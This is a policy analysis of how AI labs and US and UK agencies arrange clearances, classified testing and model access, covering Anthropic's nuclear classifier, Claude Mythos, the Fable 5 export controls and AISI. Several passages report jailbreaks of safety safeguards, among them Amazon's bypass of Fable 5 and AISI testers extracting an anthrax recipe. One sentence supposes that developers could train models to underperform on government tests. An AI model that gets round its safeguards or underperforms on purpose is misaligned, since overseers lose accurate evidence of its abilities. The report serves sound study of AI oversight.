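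A week before that letter, the president had told agencies to consider helping labs vet their staff. Just Security explains why labs might want this help. In California, an employer that buys an investigative report on a worker must disclose what the inquiry covers, and the worker can ask for a copy. A lab that suspects someone of working for a foreign intelligence service would rather not show that person the evidence. If the government did the check, it could keep its intelligence secret and send the lab only a recommendation. That would help protect model weights even if nobody at the lab got a clearance.

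### Routes without a classified contract

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can sponsor security clearances for people who protect critical infrastructure, even if their employers do no classified work. CISA describes these people as experts with specialized knowledge that the government lacks, and says it set up its program for people who have no federal job or contract. Under DHS's published criteria, those who qualify include members of a sector's leadership, infrastructure owners and operators, and senior executives with the authority to change how the infrastructure runs. A related program shares classified cyber threat information with infrastructure companies through its own process instead of the usual facility clearance.

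AI is not one of the 16 infrastructure sectors, but a lab could argue that it belongs to the information technology sector. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §662* notes that the law also lets the secretary of homeland security open the process to others. Either way, the lab's engineer might get a clearance without a contract. But DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure* provides for clearances at the Secret level, and the most useful intelligence about a state's hackers is probably classified higher.

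Agencies can also give people without security clearances access to classified information for a single briefing. In early 2022, Russian military hackers knocked much of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network offline as Russia invaded Ukraine. American intelligence officials wanted to warn other satellite operators, but many of the executives had no clearance. Via Satellite (2022) reported that the officials gave a "significant number" of them, including some whose companies had no government contracts, temporary access known as a one-time read-on. An industry group arranged the briefing.

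This case supports the general claim about everyday security work better than most of the evidence from AI. The industry group, called the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, spent most of its time on ordinary threats and sent its members three to five alerts a day. When a more serious threat appeared, the group gave officials a ready list of people to invite. The read-on happened within months of the attack, sooner than an ordinary Top Secret clearance would have been granted.

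But a briefing informs only the people who attend it. The malware used against Viasat could attack many kinds of Linux devices, and most owners of those devices did not belong to a space industry group. "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry," Niv David, a cybersecurity director at Ericsson, told the organizers. Coggins replied, in effect, that officials can recommend better defenses without disclosing the threat that prompted the advice. For many threats, such advice is enough, and no one needs a clearance to receive it.

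A third route may open for outside researchers. In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI proposed a reserve of AI experts whom the government would clear in advance and call up in a crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. In June 2026, the White House gave the government's personnel office 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government. It did not specify whether members would get clearances before a crisis.

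A reserve would suit a safety researcher at a university or nonprofit better than a lab employee. Federal law generally bars government employees, including temporary ones, from working on matters that affect their own finances. An OpenAI engineer with OpenAI shares might need a waiver to help investigate a theft from OpenAI, and perhaps also to investigate one from Anthropic.

### What guidance work counts for

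Helping to write public guidance does not qualify anyone for a clearance, because the work does not require access to classified information. An agency could sponsor contributors for clearances so that they could read classified reports while drafting, but there is no public evidence that one did.

Guidance work might indirectly help lab employees get clearances through the DHS program. An official has to nominate each candidate, and a CISA employee is more likely to think of an engineer who has commented on three drafts than of a stranger. The engineer might also be the kind of expert the program looks for. This is plausible, but there is no public example of it among the labs.

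### Clearances at the labs

A company may not use its facility clearance in advertising, but it may advertise jobs that require a clearance, so job advertisements are one of the few public clues about a company's clearances. They are only a rough guide, because an advertisement for someone to install models at an intelligence agency would suggest a contract but wouldn't show whether anyone who protects the weights can attend a classified briefing.

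Government sales offer stronger evidence. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and said agencies at the highest level of national security already used it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. These models typically run on secure servers with no connection to the public internet. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

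At least some employees of these companies almost certainly have clearances, because someone has to fix a model when it fails on a network that uncleared people cannot access. But a lab could need to clear only a few of its own engineers, because a cloud provider or a contractor such as Palantir can use its own cleared staff to run the lab's model on a classified network for the customer.

The labs have also hired people who worked with classified information in government. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, is a former defense and intelligence official. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, led technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council. The companies can benefit from their contacts without having sponsored them for clearances, but a past clearance doesn't give anyone access to new classified information without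 a current need to know.

The known evidence points to contracts and government careers as the source of these clearances. The clearances may still help with catastrophic risks, since a cleared salesperson can pass on an invitation to a colleague, and an agency that has already cleared a lab's premises can add people more easily. The contracts are commercial work, but unlike with advice for ordinary businesses, the customer is the government, which grants access because it wants the product.

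There are also signs that many researchers lack clearances. In December 2026, the NSA was considering whether to require them for AI researchers who do sensitive code-breaking work, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. The agency would hardly need such a rule if all of these researchers already had clearances. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without clearances may not learn how their own model scored on the benchmark the government uses to judge models' hacking abilities, because the government classified it.

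### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, focused on a catastrophic risk from the start. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It could not find out alone because testers need to know which details make an answer dangerous, and the government keeps many of those details secret.

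Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. For about a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. These staff already knew the secrets, so Anthropic avoided much of the problem of getting clearances for its own researchers.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first made the tests public in November 2024, about seven months after they began. A month earlier, President Biden had told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings. Anthropic and the NNSA had started before that order, though it may have helped them continue.

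### The classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the partners had built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmful and harmless ones. It should classify a physics student's question about how a reactor works as harmless and a request for help with a weapon design as harmful.

The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs based on its tests, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic's engineers turned the list into the classifier. Ideally, the NNSA would have checked the classifier on real conversations, but Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so it used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA confirmed which prompts the classifier had labeled correctly,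 and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the test.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures are good, but the test was small. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. Its miss rate was 5.2% and its overall error rate was 3.8%, so roughly three quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. If the total was just over 300, about 80 were harmless. The classifier passed all of those, but its actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. In real traffic, unlike in the test, almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless, so even a low rate would produce many false alarms.

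Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic did not report catching anyone who really wanted a weapon. Such people are presumably very rare, so the lack of a reported case is weak evidence about whether the classifier works.

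### What the comparison shows about access

The partnership does well on the first three of the four questions. People from both sides worked together for more than a year. Anthropic gained expert testing and a list of warning signs it could not have written itself, and used them against a catastrophic risk. It also promised to share its approach with other labs through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* publishes little on the subject because the details could help someone build a weapon.

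On the fourth question, nothing public suggests that guidance for ordinary businesses led to the nuclear safeguards partnership. Anthropic had contributed to the 2023 guidelines five months before the testing began, but the NCSC and CISA issued those, and the NNSA had its own reason to test Claude. The partnership also began before the deal with Palantir and Amazon and before the Pentagon contract, so it did not result from those sales. It may instead have helped them, since Axios observed that AI companies were racing for government contracts at the time, and work on nuclear safety would have made Anthropic look like a responsible supplier.

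The NNSA is an unusually easy partner, however, because it is clearly responsible for nuclear weapons and both sides could see that they needed each other. By contrast, a lab worried about AI-enabled attacks on power stations has to choose among CISA, the FBI, the NSA and the Energy Department, and a contact from earlier guidance work might help it choose.

Partnerships to prevent the theft of model weights are harder for another reason. The NNSA could turn its secrets into a list of warning signs without explaining how a bomb works. If the NSA learns that hackers have broken into a lab's supplier, the lab needs the supplier's name, and the name alone may reveal how the NSA found out. Officials can sometimes share the name without revealing the source. When they cannot, the lab needs someone with both a clearance and the authority to drop the supplier that day.

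## Claude Mythos and the NSA's access to unreleased models

In the spring of 2026, the NSA wanted a model Anthropic had trained that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any person. In most of the earlier cases, the AI company was the one that wanted something, such as a warning or a clearance from the government. The NSA got the model even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off at the time.

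### The Pentagon's label

The dispute began over Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon, which ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic would not give up its two exceptions, which the Pentagon considered too vague. Some officials also said the company might not be available when the military needed it.

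In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told companies that work with the military to remove its software from that work. The White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Anthropic sued. A judge blocked the label while the case continued, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported in early April. But Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in mid-April that Anthropic still could not take Pentagon contracts, though it could do business with the rest of the government. The Pentagon's ban remained in place in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

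### Project Glasswing

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. It found nearly all of these flaws without human direction.

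Anthropic gave the model to a limited group under its Project Glasswing program. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in free software that others rely on. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost.

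Banks and software firms wanted this security work, and it also addressed a serious danger. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that in about six months, models anyone can download would catch up at finding flaws, and that every ransomware gang would then be able to use them. Platformer added that spies now had a much stronger reason to steal Anthropic's model weights.

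Anthropic later expanded the program to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. By then the partners could find flaws faster than anyone could check and repair them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In October the company moved the partners into a broader program that security teams can apply to join.

### Who was briefed and who got the model

An Anthropic official told Nextgov that the company had briefed senior government officials on Mythos's full offensive and defensive capabilities before any external release. The official named CISA and CAISI among the agencies involved. Many Glasswing partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7, so if this account is accurate, the briefings took place in March or earlier.

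Officials who had heard about the model still had to negotiate to use it. When agencies asked whether they could, the Office of Management and Budget replied by email that it was looking into it. On April 17 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed government use of Mythos with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Two days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was already using it. One source said the NSA was among Glasswing's unnamed members. The NSA did not respond to Axios, so Security Boulevard's headline that the agency had confirmed the report is overstated.

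On April 21 Axios reported that CISA had no access. Four agencies then stood as follows.

| Agency | Did Anthropic say it had briefed the agency? | Did the agency have the model by April 21? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Yes | No |
| CAISI | Yes | Reportedly testing it |
| NSA | Not named | Yes, according to two sources |
| Treasury | Not named | Negotiating |

CISA did not get access to Claude Mythos, which counts against the claim that commercial security work helps agencies get access to unreleased models. CISA had done more of that work with AI companies than any other American agency. It had issued the 2023 guidelines, to which Anthropic contributed, run the 2024 exercises and written the playbook. That history may have helped it get a briefing, though Anthropic had good reason to brief the agency that protects infrastructure anyway.

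CISA may simply not have pushed hard for access because it had few experts to spare. It had lost staff, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that month that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Either way, infrastructure companies often look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first, and in April it would have had to advise them about a model it could not try.

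### What the NSA did with Mythos

Early reports did not explain why the NSA wanted Mythos. Most organizations with access were using it to search their own networks for flaws. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the newspaper reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations and could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. But Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of the same report, says nobody has confirmed whether Mythos is used in offensive missions.

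If the report is right, a few Anthropic employees were working alongside NSA staff, which is much closer cooperation than exchanging comments on a draft. They presumably needed security clearances, and if so, they got them for the usual reason, which is that the government wanted their employer's product.

The evidence about defensive work is better. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, citing NSA director General Joshua Rudd, said Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The Economist's defense editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* explains that the official described the work as red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a network to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does.

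An official gave the Associated Press a similar account. The version on KIRO 7 says the testing went through Project Glasswing, and The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* reports that Mythos found some flaws within hours.

Even in this milder version, the NSA is using the relationship to address a serious national danger. Hostile states want to get into classified networks, and the NSA can fix the flaws its testers find. It is harder to say whether offensive work makes anyone safer. Agencies are known to keep some flaws secret so they can use them against other countries, but the same flaws may exist in American systems. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov that the government would have to be able to defend its own infrastructure against whatever it exploited abroad.

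### Executive Order 14409

President Trump tried to formalize this kind of access in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, which also created the clearinghouse for software flaws. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

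The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and defense. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together. The access comes with conditions to protect the company's secrets, including safeguards against insiders. The president added that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

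The 30 days come before the first trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If the framework had covered Mythos Preview, the government could have had it about a month before the Glasswing partners did, perhaps in February, when the Pentagon was cutting Anthropic off.

CISA fared better under the order than it had in April. It has a formal role in designing the framework, and the president told it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. This is ordinary security work that bears directly on attacks on infrastructure. CISA's role depends on the order, though, and not on any relationship it had built with the labs.

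The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could help agencies find dangerous abilities earlier, but notes that the president did not define a "covered frontier model" and that a major developer could decline to take part. It also says federal systems might collect so much sensitive information about models that they became a target for theft, which the policy is partly meant to prevent.

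The review also exempts open models, whose code users can customize. Many of these models come from Chinese companies. An executive at a company that officials had briefed on the policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The ARTEX attacks that autumn supported the executive's point, since the attackers mostly used Chinese models.

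*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, August 27, 2026) reported that the NSA had a key role in the new voluntary testing program. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

### The memorandum of June 5

Three days after the order, the president signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that told the NSA and other agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. The White House also wanted agencies to give their national security staff the most advanced models "without delay", and gave them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt models from several companies.

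The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic closely matches the rule that no vendor may be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. The order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the president's policies also covers subcontractors, so a lab in a dispute could not simply sell its model through a firm such as Palantir.

Agency heads who grant a temporary exception must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The permitted reasons include testing and evaluation, which would cover the NSA's red-teaming with Mythos. The White House apparently expected that agencies might still need a company after a dispute with it.

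### Amazon's warning and the export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its next model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both worldwide.

The administration was already angry with Anthropic. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened export controls because a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the organization was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing a threat.

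Then Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to say he was worried about Anthropic's models. His call is one of the clearest examples in these cases of a company warning the government about a possible catastrophic risk. Jassy did not need a trusted channel, because he could call a cabinet member. But Bessent did not oversee AI testing, and staff at CAISI or the NSA would have been better able to judge the finding.

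Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the finding was minor because every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. An administration official replied that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Another source said the company had at first refused to act, but a source close to Anthropic denied this.

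The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and did not explain the concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its legal basis was also unusual, because the department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

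Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 because of the controls. The controls applied only to foreign persons, so the agency's analysts presumably lost the model because Anthropic had shut it off for everyone. Defense One reported that some analysts may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. But the official who corrected Warner's remark said the NSA's red teams no longer had Mythos at all, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. An important government test of classified networks therefore depended on a company's early access program, and the administration accidentally interrupted it.

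### How Anthropic got its models back

Officials and Anthropic's technical staff worked on the problem for the next two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. Its announcement does not mention the NSA by name, so it is unclear when the red teams got Mythos back.

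According to DW, Lutnick set conditions, writing in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic itself promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and assign technical staff to work with government testers.

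These promises come closer to a trusted channel than CISA's voluntary playbook does, because Anthropic has committed in advance to report certain things. But Anthropic made the promises under pressure, and Lutnick could reimpose the controls if he thought it had broken them. The episode may also make companies less candid. The day after Jassy raised his concern, the government effectively took two products off the market. A lab that discovers a similar flaw in its own model now has a reason to check its facts, and perhaps to fix the flaw quietly, before reporting it.

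### CAISI loses ground

CAISI lost influence over unreleased models while the NSA gained it, even though CAISI's relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic dated back to the Biden administration.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. The White House asked him to resign within days, and some officials attributed this to the feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report that Burns lasted four days and lost the job because of his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder version, in which the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. Fall resigned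 in July, and the director of NIST became CAISI's acting head, Axios reported.

In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. A month earlier, the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The president did not mention CAISI in the part of NSPM-11 about AI threats, and the White House did not name it among the agencies that developed Gold Eagle. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

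OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role and called for more resources for it. Republican senator Budd argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that more CAISI research would help American developers, and sent a copy to the NSA's director.

A company that invests in a relationship with one agency risks seeing that agency lose its authority, as CAISI did. The labs' contacts at CAISI still knew the labs' models well, but the power to decide which models the government examines had moved to the NSA. Personal ties can also do harm. Burns would have known whom to call at Anthropic, and in April 2026 the White House apparently saw that as a reason to remove him.

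CAISI's technical work still mattered. In June its researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. Lutnick is unlikely to have lifted the controls so soon if his own department's experts had disagreed.

### Secrecy

The NSA's new role worries people who want the public to be able to check the government's decisions about AI. Hickok points out that the order doesn't require an unclassified report to Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role. Smaller AI companies, academics and journalists will not know where the threshold lies, how officials chose it, or whether they apply it consistently. The government, by contrast, publishes at least some of its criteria for judging the safety of drugs and cars, and courts and outside experts can eventually look at the records.

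Hickok also objects that an intelligence agency will help decide which organizations get early access to the most capable models. An administration could use this power to reward some companies and punish others. She adds that foreign governments are unlikely to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

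The June directive drew similar complaints. The government did not publish it, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued that private, one-off orders leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Because the reasons were not public, some people suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute.

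Hickok acknowledges that defenders of the order have a good reason for keeping the benchmark secret. If foreign hackers knew what it tested, they could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train their models to do well on the tests, or badly if they wanted to avoid the label. BGR, a lobbying firm, called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI.

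This reply justifies less secrecy than the government has adopted. It is a strong argument for hiding the test questions and perhaps individual scores, but a weak one for hiding how many models the NSA has reviewed, which companies take part or whether the reviews finish within 30 days. CAISI had published assessments of models for some time, and the officials who ended this practice did not publicly point to any harm from it.

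The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the partnerships work. If the NSA found that an unreleased model could shut down a power grid, and the developer fixed the problem, the public would probably never hear of it.

### What carried the relationship through the dispute

The NSA most likely kept working with Anthropic because it needed the model. In April an administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. The official gave the example of the Energy Department, which cares little about the fight over autonomous weapons but a great deal about Chinese attacks on the power grid. Even officials who disliked Anthropic thought the government needed its models. A defense official had said during the dispute that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good".

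Personal trust mattered more for how well the two sides got along. Companies saw Bessent as a sober official, and he worried about what Mythos could do to banks. Wiles listened to him, which helped reopen communication with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In June the lack of trust did damage. An official complained that some colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now felt "They screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic and the administration seemed to speak different languages. If officials had trusted the company more, they might have spent a few days checking Amazon's finding before acting.

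However, Bessent was interested because of the model. He would have had little reason to repair relations with Anthropic if Mythos had been no better than rival models at finding flaws in banks' software.

Earlier security work played a smaller part. Anthropic says its new commitments build on nearly two years of work with the government on testing models before release, and the people who did that work could start on the Amazon problem immediately. But they had been testing for severe risks from the beginning. No public information connects the NSA's access with the guidance for ordinary businesses, and CISA, which had done the most to produce that guidance, did not have access to the model.

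The best argument on the other side is Glasswing, a program with obvious commercial appeal that led to work on classified networks. Anthropic set it up largely so that companies could repair their own software, and it also gave the NSA's red teams their authority to use Mythos. This happened within weeks, though, without the years of gradually growing trust that the claim describes, and the NSA probably would not have been interested if the model had been ordinary.

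Most of the help also went from Anthropic to the NSA, which got Mythos and perhaps several engineers. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Nextgov in April that the government should make amends with Anthropic and help it prevent Chinese theft of its models. There is no public sign that the NSA warned Anthropic about such a theft in return for Mythos, and in December experts were still calling for the labs to get classified briefings.

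A company has this leverage only while its model is clearly better than the alternatives. By August, Pentagon officials were telling reporters that the military had kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI despite its ban on Anthropic. A lab with an average model would have had much less to offer in a similar dispute, and a safety researcher with only a warning would have had nothing to offer the NSA in return for its attention.

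## The United Kingdom: the NCSC and the AI Security Institute

In April 2026 CISA had to advise American infrastructure companies about Claude Mythos, a model it could not try. The NCSC does much the same job in Britain, but it could ask AISI, which had tested the model. Since 2023 the British government has had separate bodies for writing security advice for everyone and for testing advanced AI for severe risks. Britain gives some idea of how a country can work with AI labs without relying on the people who write guidance for businesses.

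| Job | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Security advice for businesses and infrastructure | NCSC | CISA, with the NSA for defense contractors |
| Testing advanced models | AISI | CAISI and, since June 2026, increasingly the NSA |
| Intelligence on foreign hackers | GCHQ, which includes the NCSC | NSA, among others |

### What each body does

Most of the NCSC's advice would suit any organization with a computer network. Its Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that a firm has basic protections in place, and its free Early Warning service alerts members to possible attacks. Certifications rose by almost 20% in a year and Early Warning enrollment by 52%, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The NCSC also produced a code of practice on AI security with the science ministry. Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* says the code will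 form the basis of a global standard. IT Pro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that in September 2026 the NCSC advised security teams on which defensive tasks they could safely hand to AI agents.

AISI has a narrower job. The UK government set it up to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). Its staff look for ways models could help with cyberattacks, help make chemical and biological weapons, or manipulate people. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Staff pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

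The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, ministers said AISI would concentrate on the most serious risks rather than bias or freedom of speech, and would build on the NCSC's expertise.

### How AISI met the labs

AISI's contacts with the labs began with their chief executives. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and The Star traces the institute to that meeting. The government first created a taskforce on frontier AI. BusinessCloud reported that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, agreed to join the taskforce's advisory board about 11 weeks after it launched. Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in early November.

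The NCSC and CISA published their joint guidelines later that month. NCSC staff had presumably been talking to the companies while drafting the guidelines, so some engineers may have first met British officials that way. But AISI didn't need those introductions, because the prime minister had already met the heads of all three labs. AISI also had a tie to GCHQ from the start, through the taskforce's board.

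The written agreements came later and commit the parties to little. Anthropic and the UK science ministry signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February 2025. Most of it concerns using AI to improve public services. Under one clause, Anthropic and AISI will continue their existing research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. It does not mention the NCSC, and it gives AISI no right to see a model before release. In the United States, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums in 2024 that covered access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*.

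In practice AISI has had much better access than the Anthropic memorandum suggests. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, for tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained its classifiers in response. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Google DeepMind agreed to a deeper partnership with AISI in December 2025.

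This is more than a company would give an agency in return for comments on a draft, and AISI got it because it was looking for severe risks. But the companies do not tell AISI how they train their best models, and AISI cannot make them fix anything.

### The route to the intelligence services

In 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and was replaced by Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute. AISI lost an obvious intelligence contact at its head office, but GCHQ gained a senior official who knows how the institute works and probably knows whom to contact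 at the labs.

AISI has also recruited more junior staff from the intelligence agencies. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. The Star does not name the agencies, but they almost certainly include the intelligence services, because AISI works with Britain's national security agencies on emerging threats. What AISI learns from testing a lab's model can therefore reach GCHQ without anyone at the lab holding a security clearance.

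Information could also go from the government to the labs. AISI staff with clearances could read a classified report about how a foreign state uses AI, build a test around it, and tell the lab only which weakness to fix. The NNSA did something similar when it turned nuclear secrets into a list of warning signs that Anthropic could use. There is no public example of AISI doing this.

The NCSC and AISI are also both involved in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the Foreign Office, two universities and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*. AISI contributes to LASR, although *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* says that much of their work seems to overlap.

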